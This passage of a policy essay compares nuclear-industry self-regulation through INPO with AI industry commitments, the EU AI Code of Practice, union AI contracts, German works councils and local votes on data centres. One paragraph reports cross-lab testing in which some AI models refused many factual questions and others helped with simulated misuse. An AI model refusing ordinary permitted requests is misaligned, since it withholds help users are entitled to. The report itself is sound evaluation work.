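In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. By December the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the classic account of it. The title echoes a utility boss who told his fellow chief executives that each of them was a hostage of all the others. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why he was right. The public could get its electricity from coal or gas instead, so one more accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country.

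INPO inspects far more seriously than Responsible Care did in its first decade. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people visited each of 66 sites every two years. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest joined from other utilities for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, and it matched industry salaries to attract inspectors who knew at least as much as the people they inspected.

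The inspectors gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive told Rees that this was management by embarrassment, and that none of them wanted their peers to see them as poor performers.

A poor grade from INPO could embarrass a utility and also raise its insurance bill. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company they own together, which considered the grades and charged less for the better sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equally good form of oversight, and none ever tried. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can also close a plant.

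INPO's most famous success depended on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators were sleeping on duty. Several more inspections and some stern letters did not fix them. The NRC ordered the plant to shut, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO harshly criticized the owner's plan for reopening, and in 1988 the company's top managers lost their jobs. Other utilities concluded that INPO could end careers, but removing these managers had taken more than three years and a government order.

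The secrecy of INPO's grades seems to help it work. At first INPO sent its reports on each plant to the whole industry, and Taylor and Wolak relate that inspectors softened their language because chief executives were nervous about who might read them. The reports grew franker once INPO sent them only to the plant's owner. But secrecy also means the public learns less. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, confirmed that the NRC was still doing its own inspections, but found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

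American nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable after 1979. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their output rose from less than half of capacity in the early 1970s to about 91% in 2010. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Over the same years, the NRC also tightened its rules, fewer and more experienced companies came to own the plants, and regulators began to reward plants for running more hours. INPO has also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which both it and the NRC had been inspecting for years. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

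### When do companies keep the promise?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They used records of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had told the government that they would audit themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through. An association can therefore help a willing company improve, but it probably won't reform a bad one, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

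Together, these results suggest that self-regulation needs somebody outside the company who can see what it really does and somebody who can penalise it for doing badly. King adds that good programmes have a forum for changing their rules. INPO also had some luck. James Ellis, then its chief executive, listed what set nuclear power apart from other industries that had considered copying INPO: a single accident that transformed everyone's thinking, regional utilities that competed little, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Taylor and Wolak add that government regulated the price of electricity, so utilities had little extra profit to gain by taking risks with a reactor.

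| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's disaster hurts all | Yes, possibly fatally | Yes, through reputation | Uncertain |
| Informed people see real performance | Peers, on site for two weeks | Each company assessed itself | Some outside tests, mostly the companies' own reports |
| Laggards pay | Premiums, lost jobs, a shutdown | No expulsions | Little in the United States, fines in the EU |
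| Small reward for cutting corners | Regulated prices | Ordinary competition | A race for customers and investors |
| Few secrets | Nearly identical plants | Some trade secrets | Methods and weights closely guarded |

AI developers may not be hostages of each other in the way nuclear utilities are. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, where firms did little to restrain one another before the crash of 2008 because everybody thought the economy could not do without banks. AI companies look more like banks. If one company's model helped someone shut down a power grid, governments would be angry, but hospitals and firms that depend on a rival's model would lobby hard to keep it running. But the utilities did not feel like hostages before Three Mile Island either, and the AI industry has not yet had an accident on that scale.

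### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association for developers of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities and helps pay for outside safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which resembles INPO's practice of warning every plant about a fault found at one. The group is small, which makes free riding easier to spot. But the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and a company that left would not lose a licence or its insurance. Developers who never joined can also damage the reputation of those who did. When the Forum reached six members, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies were still outside it.

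Rival AI companies can examine one another's work to some extent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic's testers thought some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's testers found that Anthropic's models refused to answer a large share of factual questions. Both criticisms were useful, and neither company had to reveal its training methods. But the tests could not show how either company protects its weights or decides that a model is ready for release, which an INPO team would ask about at the start of a visit.

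The best-known promises came in July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and developing ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

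Those zeros probably exaggerate the neglect, because the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a careful company may keep quiet about its security. An outsider reading the scores cannot tell a discreet company from a careless one. INPO solved that problem by sending inspectors into its members' plants. The White House had no inspectors, and the administration that collected the companies' promises left office in January 2025.

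Many developers have also written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025, most after signing commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would accept or said clearly at what point it would stop development.

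The same researchers calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on each point would have scored 52%. That is a good argument for an association, since companies could make much of the improvement without new ideas, through the sort of exchange that INPO arranges between plants, although they would still miss nearly half the marks.

Companies also write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, and two revisions show the free-rider problem. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back its own training whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping while others went ahead might not make anyone safer. Both companies may be right about their own situation, because a developer that pauses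 alone bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, like the company in the example that spends $6 million to get back $1 million. The usual remedy is for all of them to agree to stop, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products, so they would want a government's approval first.

A legislature can also make a company's own promises binding. The 2025 California law that protects employees of AI companies who report dangers also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The company, which knows its models, decides what the framework says, and the state has the easier job of checking whether the company follows it. But a company that faces penalties for breaking its promises may promise less.

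### Private technical standards

A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as the shape of a plug or the procedure for testing a brake. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that the best available way to govern AI is mainly through voluntary standards, written by industry together with academics and civil society. People close to the technology write these standards, so the standards draw on their expertise. Standards bodies can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law, and rival standards can compete until users find out which works. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws do.

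Mueller and Yoo draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They argue that standards should be compared with legislation as it really is, slow and often ill-informed. They admit that standards are not binding, that the bodies that write them may come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain, and that smaller groups struggle to take part. Mueller and Yoo think careful design and some government support can manage these problems.

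American offshore drilling is a bad precedent for relying on industry associations to keep their members in line. The American Petroleum Institute was the industry's chief lobbyist, but it also wrote much of the industry's safety guidance, and the federal government adopted many of its practices as regulations. Industry representatives told the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. For years the institute fought a rule that would have made every operator run a full safety-management system. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies drilled in both places. The commission wanted the oil industry to have its own version of INPO, the nuclear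 industry's safety organization, but insisted that it be independent of the industry's lobbyists.

European experience with AI standards has been discouraging too. In 2023 the EU asked its private standards bodies to write the technical detail for its rules on high-risk AI. They missed their 2025 deadline, and the Commission then proposed to postpone the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main committee worked for companies or consultancies. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that a committee writing under a statute is slower than one writing for the market. But a market committee would also find it hard to answer the unsettled questions these bodies faced, such as how to measure whether a hiring tool is fair.

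Standards do the most good when someone outside the industry insists on them. A small hospital that cannot test a triage tool could refuse to buy one unless its maker meets a standard for testing across age groups and languages. The hospital would then benefit from expertise it could not afford to hire. This fits subsidiarity, because a larger body helps a smaller one but leaves it in charge of the decision. The arrangement works only if the standard specifies how well the tool must perform. Many existing AI standards instead describe the management procedures a company should have, as the chemical industry's codes did, and a company can follow them all and still sell a bad tool.

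### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest towards combining industry knowledge with public regulation. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable models. The Act states these duties broadly and provides for a code of practice to spell them out. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They worked from September 2024 to July 2025 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups.

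This is an unusual kind of co-regulation because the developers commented on the rules but did not write them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the companies, unlike other participants, had their own workshops with the drafters. Some influence of this sort is hard to avoid when only the developers know what a given test would cost them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A refusal matters less here than it would in a trade association, because the Act binds Meta anyway and a company that has not signed must persuade the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Signing gives companies a clearer way to show compliance, so they have a reason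 to join beyond the reputational benefit.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a company to reduce a risk, and, as a last resort, restrict a model or take it off the European market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

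The Code still leaves a lot to the companies. Each developer of the most capable models writes its own safety framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as chemical companies chose their own targets. It must also assign responsibility for four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement. The company must also give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a dangerous model gets out, the regulator will at least know whom to ask. But a company can easily name people on paper without giving them real authority, so the AI Office would need to check that they can actually delay a release.

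The EU's AI Office needs people who understand the models as well as the developers do. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 4,000 staff and a budget of around $1 billion to oversee 104 reactors, and inspectors from the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked alongside it. The AI Office had roughly 125 people in 2025 for all its work, from research policy to enforcement, and the companies it supervises can pay an engineer several times what it can. INPO dealt with the same problem by matching industry salaries and borrowing staff from the plants. The AI Office could hire outside evaluators. The companies could also lend engineers to inspect their rivals, if each could trust the others' engineers to keep its secrets.

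## What can unions and works councils decide about AI at work?

Workplaces already employ people who understand the work, whereas the EU's AI Office has to hire experts on the models it oversees. A triage nurse can probably tell within a month whether an AI's ranking of patients helps her or only adds something to check, and she has to keep using the tool if it is bad. Staff therefore have a strong claim under subsidiarity to help decide how their employer uses AI. A nurse can rarely press that claim alone, because a manager can replace her if she refuses to use the tool, so staff usually need a union or an elected committee.

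The claim weakens where other people bear the effects. Suppose the triage tool records every time a nurse overrules its ranking. The nurses may want the hospital to delete the record, because a manager could use it to discipline them. Patients may be safer if somebody studies the overrides that went wrong, but they have no vote in a nurses' union. Neither do job seekers whom the hospital turns away because a deal protects existing staff. A call centre that accepts costly limits on AI can also lose its contracts to a rival that has accepted none, and its staff may then lose their jobs.

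Workers have two main ways to get a say. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates a contract with employers and can strike if it dislikes their offer. Under statutory co-determination, the law gives elected employees a share in certain decisions, whether or not they could win a strike.

### The writers' agreements

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates jointly for the big studios and streaming services. This solves part of the problem of competition from rivals, because no studio in the alliance can undercut another by refusing the terms.

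In Article 72 of the contract, which contains the AI terms, the companies agree that AI is not a person, so it cannot be a writer and nothing it produces counts as "literary material" (WGA, 2023). Writers' pay and credit depend on this definition. If a studio asks a writer to rewrite a screenplay that a chatbot produced, it must tell her where the text came from. It must also pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material, which together come to more than the rate for a rewrite. The chatbot's version does not count as source material when the guild decides who gets the credit. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise her script, he gets the rewrite rate and her script counts towards the credit.

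The clause works well because nobody has to judge whether the chatbot's draft was any good. A studio may use AI, but doing so does not reduce what it pays the first writer. The studio cannot require a writer to use a program that generates scripts, and a writer cannot use one without the studio's permission. The studio can still require the use of software that checks for plagiarism.

Article 72 does not forbid studios to film scripts that no human wrote, but the companies promise not to use AI text to evade the article's terms on pay and credit. American copyright law has so far not protected text without a human author, which gives studios another reason to hire human writers.

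In 2023 the two sides left the question of training AI on writers' scripts to the courts. The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, requires a company to tell the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for training, and to meet to discuss the licence, including any payment, if the guild asks (WGA, 2026). The duty to notify applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and is training a commercial system, open to the public, that creates new material. A studio that trained its own model on its own scripts would not have to tell the guild under this clause. The guild can ask about such plans at the meetings on AI that each company must hold at least twice a year on request, but those meetings are confidential.

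The contract also cannot bind AI developers, who never signed it, so the guild has turned to the courts too. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two briefs from October 2026 supporting the *New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. On the same page, the guild advises writers to refuse if a studio wants AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, since a transcript amounts to a free piece of writing, a problem a legislature would be unlikely to think of.

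If a studio breaks the agreement, the guild can file a grievance and take it to arbitration. The 2026 text names the arbitrators who may hear cases in Los Angeles and New York, so neither side can pick a friendly one when a dispute begins. Enforcement still depends on somebody noticing the breach. A writer who receives an unlabeled outline may suspect that a chatbot wrote it but will find that hard to prove.

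### The screen actors' agreement

Actors have a different problem, because AI can copy their faces and voices. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a four-year agreement with the studios in 2026, and Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the members who voted approved it. Much of the agreement concerns digital replicas, or computer-made copies of a particular performer. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes.

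| Use of AI | Earlier agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Making a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Dubbing a performance into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least a day performer's rate, and repeat fees where a live performance would earn them |
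| Altering a performance within what the actor "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | No limit on which script | Only a script that the actor had by the last day of performing the scene |

Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if its use requires the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work. This protects the union's bargaining power, since a strike achieves little if the studio can keep filming with copies of the strikers. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules, including arbitration.

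The hardest negotiations were over "synthetics", realistic AI performers such as Tilly Norwood who are not copies of any identifiable actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, observers expected the union to ask for a levy equal to what a human actor would have earned, and studio sources called it a nonstarter. The studios agreed instead to use a synthetic in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. A producer must notify the union and bargain over the use. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator can award damages greater than the human actor's pay.

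The contract does not define "significant additional value", so the deterrent depends on what producers expect an arbitrator to award. Suppose a role would cost $20,000 with a human and $2,000 with a synthetic. A $20,000 levy would always wipe out the $18,000 saving. If the union won only half its cases, the awards in those cases would have to average $36,000 to offset the saving. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay could deter a producer who has already booked a studio more than the damages would. He also thinks the uncertainty deters companies. That is plausible for the first few productions, but a producer who wins an early case would have much less to fear.

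### The German works council

In Germany, employees of any private establishment with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Its members work for the company, and unions separately negotiate wages for whole industries. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, tells employers that co-determination is "a veto right, not a consultation right". If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

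A German works council has power over a lot of AI because it has a say over technology that can monitor staff, and most business software records who did what. In January 2024 a works council asked Hamburg's labour court to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The court refused, because employees used private accounts in a web browser and the company could not see what they typed. A system that made jobs duller without recording anybody would give the council weaker rights, mainly to information and consultation. If AI led to mass redundancies, the council could usually force the employer to negotiate compensation, but it could not forbid the dismissals.

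Works council members are rarely software experts, so the law helps them become better informed. Section 80(3) lets a council call in an expert at the employer's expense when its work requires one. Employers could previously dispute whether it did, but since June 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is and what the advice costs. The same reform obliged employers to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. It also made clear that the council keeps its say over guidelines for hiring and dismissal if an AI system drafts them. This comes close to what Pius XI wanted from a higher body, since the state helps the smaller body decide without paying for anything or making decisions about the software itself.

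*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies with works councils, and of council members at 233 of them. Thirty-one companies reported a special agreement on AI, up from four in the 2024 survey. This is still a small minority, since 62% of the companies were using AI in regular operations, though general IT agreements cover some of those systems. Councils had much better access to information and training than a year earlier. Some companies involved their councils regularly. In those that did not, management and councils fought over how long pilot projects should last, how to handle performance data, and whether to bring in outside experts, a dispute the 2021 reform has evidently not ended.

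Employers can also avoid the council. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026) found that in German companies, sellers may emphasize the AI in a product to win a budget for it, or downplay it to keep the works council from looking closely. Companies can also place personnel functions beyond the reach of local councils and of strict German or EU law.

### Does representation change what happens?

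The best recent evidence concerns robots, which German factories adopted earlier than AI. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combines a survey of German workplaces with the employment records of their staff. It matches each worker at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in the same industry and occupation. It does this separately for plants with and without works councils, then compares the results. This removes much of the difference between the two groups of plants, though it cannot rule out that plants with councils are also better managed.

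When robots arrived, works councils raised the share of existing production workers who kept their jobs by about 4 percentage points. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, mainly because they avoided pay cuts. The councils did not slow the adoption of robots, but plants with councils bought better robots rather than more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was already about 5 percentage points higher at these plants, and the gap widened to about 15 points while the robots were being introduced. The effect on jobs disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, because companies then had their own reasons to keep people.

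In a 2016 German survey, however, workplaces with works councils had less digital technology overall than those without, and had more only where many employees did physically demanding work. Councils may welcome machines that lift heavy boxes for employees but be warier of software that monitors their typing.

Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, says the effect of worker voice on AI "remains largely unstudied". Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed only companies with councils, so they cannot compare them with companies without one. About a third of the managers and council members saw a slight loss of jobs from AI. Among companies whose productivity had risen, 70% said they had cut overtime and 40% that they had cut staff. Managers and councils both reported greater acceptance of AI than in 2024. heise online's *AI Turbo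 in Operation*, a news report on the survey, adds that employees' acceptance often depends on involving the council. Involving the council may increase acceptance, but companies that treat their staff well probably both consult the council and have more of their employees' trust.

### The employers' objection

Employers object that a veto slows them down. An AI supplier may release a new version every few months, and they argue that a company that has to negotiate each one will fall behind competitors in countries without works councils. A bad agreement can be worse than a slow one, because it may bind the company to terms that its next system cannot meet.

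The robot study is only a partial answer. Councils did not hold up that technology, but offices update software far more often than factories buy robots. A better answer lies in how the two sides write the agreement. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of personnel, recommends involving the council early and writing rules for categories of AI use instead of named products. An agreement could, for example, allow any tool that summarises documents and ban any tool that scores individuals. Updates would then need no new talks unless they moved a tool into a different category. But a supplier can add scoring to a summarising tool without drawing attention to it, so the council would need notice of changes and someone who can understand them.

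### The outsiders' objection

Economists have long worried that worker representatives protect insiders, the people who already have jobs, at the expense of everyone else. The robot study gives this worry some support. If four more workers in every hundred keep their jobs and the plant needs the same number of people as before, there are four fewer openings for newcomers. AI may also affect job applicants directly, and they do not vote for the works council that negotiates over it. About 11% of the companies in the Weizenbaum Institute's survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack used AI for a first screening of applications.

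One reply is that insiders have different prospects. Findeisen and his colleagues found that younger workers who lost their jobs to automation moved smoothly into new ones, while older workers were more likely to stay unemployed. Protecting the older workers therefore prevented a larger loss. Plants with councils also became more productive, which may have let them hire more later. Collective agreements protect some newcomers as well, since a first-time screenwriter a studio hires next year gets the same AI terms as a veteran, though none of this helps a writer the studio never hires.

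A legislature can protect outsiders without abolishing the insiders' rights by giving each group the part of the decision that affects it most. The Works Constitution Act gives councils co-determination only where a statute or collective agreement has not already settled the matter. A law could therefore require every hospital to keep a record of overruled AI rankings for safety investigators, and staff representatives could still negotiate whether managers may use that record to discipline a nurse.

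### How many workers have a say?

Most workers in the United States have neither a union nor a works council. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, counts 16.5 million workers with union representation in 2025, or 11.2% of wage and salary workers. Most of their contracts were not written with AI in mind. American law also makes German-style councils hard to set up without a union, because it forbids employers to support employee committees that bargain over working conditions. Unions have tried to gain influence in other ways, such as a 2023 partnership in which Microsoft agreed to draw on workers' expertise when it develops AI, and some unions now accept money from AI companies.

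In Germany, works councils represent about 40% of the workforce, and collective agreements cover about half of employees. Stettes, in *Proliferation of works councils and the desire for interest representation*, finds councils in only 7% of establishments with five or more employees, a share that has fallen over the long run. Councils cover a much larger share of workers than of establishments because they are common in big companies and rare in small ones. In 2015 they covered 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees, but 9% in plants with five to 50. Stettes points out that many small firms consult their staff directly, and that satisfied employees are less likely to want a council. But without a council, even satisfied employees have no veto if their employer later buys software that scores them.

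The Act also exempts churches and their charities, out of respect for their right to govern themselves. A nurse in a Catholic hospital in Cologne therefore has a staff committee under church rules instead of a works council. Here the principle protects one mediating institution, the church, from another, the works council, and the church decides what rights the nurse has.

Legislation can protect workers who have no union or works council. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2026, requires companies such as delivery apps to disclose automated monitoring and provide human review of significant decisions. It also gives workers' representatives rights to information and consultation. As *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes, the directive gives unions some tools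 that do not depend on winning recognition at each company, but it covers only platform work. An office worker at a small firm without a council can still complain to a data protection authority, but no colleague has the right to negotiate for her.

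## What can local and voluntary communities decide about AI?

A works council can delay a purchase because a statute backs it, and a union can strike. The residents of a town, the speakers of a language and the volunteers who write an encyclopedia usually have neither power, and few of them have a contract with an AI company. Elinor Ostrom, who had earlier compared small police forces with large ones, produced the best evidence that users can manage a shared resource themselves. Until the 1980s, many scholars doubted this and recommended that the state or a private owner take over such resources.

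### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked at communities that had kept such resources productive for a long time. Their rules varied, but she identified eight general features, which she called design principles.

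*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 later studies relevant to these principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theoretical arguments. The researchers also coded 77 cases, noting where they could whether each community had succeeded and which principles it met. They split three principles in two. The totals below vary because few cases had complete information.

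| Principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules of use that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
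| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Government accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Small bodies nested inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

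Monitors help, but more than a third of the failures had them too. Only one failure in nine had monitors who were accountable to the users. In Nepal, households near one forest paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The last two principles distinguish successes from failures least well, since 13 of 20 failures met each of them.

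These are correlations, and in some cases the causation could be reversed. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once the trees are disappearing. Researchers who had Ostrom's list in mind may also have been inclined to find her principles at work, but the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as the rest.

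A community that deals with AI can meet several of these conditions without outside permission. A tribe or a club knows who its members are. It can let them vote on rules, choose some of them to watch for breaches, and warn offenders before expelling them. But it usually doesn't control the resource. Villagers protect inshore fisheries mainly by keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds, whereas a parish can't stop a developer from changing or withdrawing a model. A model also isn't a common-pool resource, because one person's use leaves as much for the next. However, AI draws on electricity, water and volunteer labour, which do run short, and communities sometimes control those.

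### Towns that refuse data centres

A town's strongest influence over AI comes from its power over land. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures about data centers, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, though other counts differ slightly. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

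Local data centre measures varied in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of them were in Ohio. Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Sunbury, Defiance and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes use. A Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so officials can still approve a project.

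Voters mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that citizens started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio measures passed with over 70% of the vote. These margins are large for an issue on which the parties had no settled position.

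Councils had been restricting data centers well before the vote. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counted 603 restrictions in 445 counties from January 2017 to October 2026, 534 of them in 2026, and matched them to 2,191 projects. Restrictions seemed to stop construction most often when a county adopted them within six months of the project's announcement. At that stage a developer may have bought land and signed contracts but often has no permits, so the council can still refuse the project. Later it can usually only negotiate terms. Early restrictions may also be more common where the project was already weak, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

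Companies usually get concessions from local governments by threatening to build elsewhere. Miklian points out that this threat does little to sway residents who want the company to build elsewhere. It still works on officials who want the tax revenue, and they often negotiate in private. In Augusta, Georgia, officials approved a $2 billion data centre in 2022 without a public hearing, and a woman who had bought a house ten minutes' walk away learned of it afterwards. Mahoney (2026), in *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say*, describes her case and reports that majority-Black communities are more than twice as likely as majority-white ones to host a data centre, and far less likely to hear about it before approval.

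When one town refuses a data centre, another town with less information or money may get it. The distribution of bans is consistent with this. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that only a quarter of nearly 700 local bans were in rural areas, although developers plan to put two-thirds of new facilities there. If Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas*, are right that places with strong economies gain most, data centres may be moving to the places that benefit least. But cities have hosted data centres for longer and so had reason to write rules earlier, which could also explain why they have more bans. Measuring the shift would require following each rejected company to its next site, as Miklian suggests.

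Refusing a data centre also doesn't protect a town's residents from its costs if it is built elsewhere. PJM, the country's largest regional grid operator, pays power stations to be available at peak times. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites a $6.3 billion increase in those charges across 13 states and the District of Columbia, and an analysis attributing roughly half of the rise in such costs to growing peak demand, driven mainly by data centres. A household in one of those states may pay towards a data centre hundreds of miles away, in a town where it has no vote.

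Political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks local officials should try to protect residents by negotiating better terms for data centers before refusing them (*Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers*, 2026). A city with a good lawyer and a strong economy could do that. Nicholas Liu replies, in effect, that most places can't, because underfunded local governments are too weak to bargain with developers (*"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, 2026). A moratorium, or temporary ban, can give a weak council time. Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a 180-day moratorium in March 2026 to write its conditions with the public.

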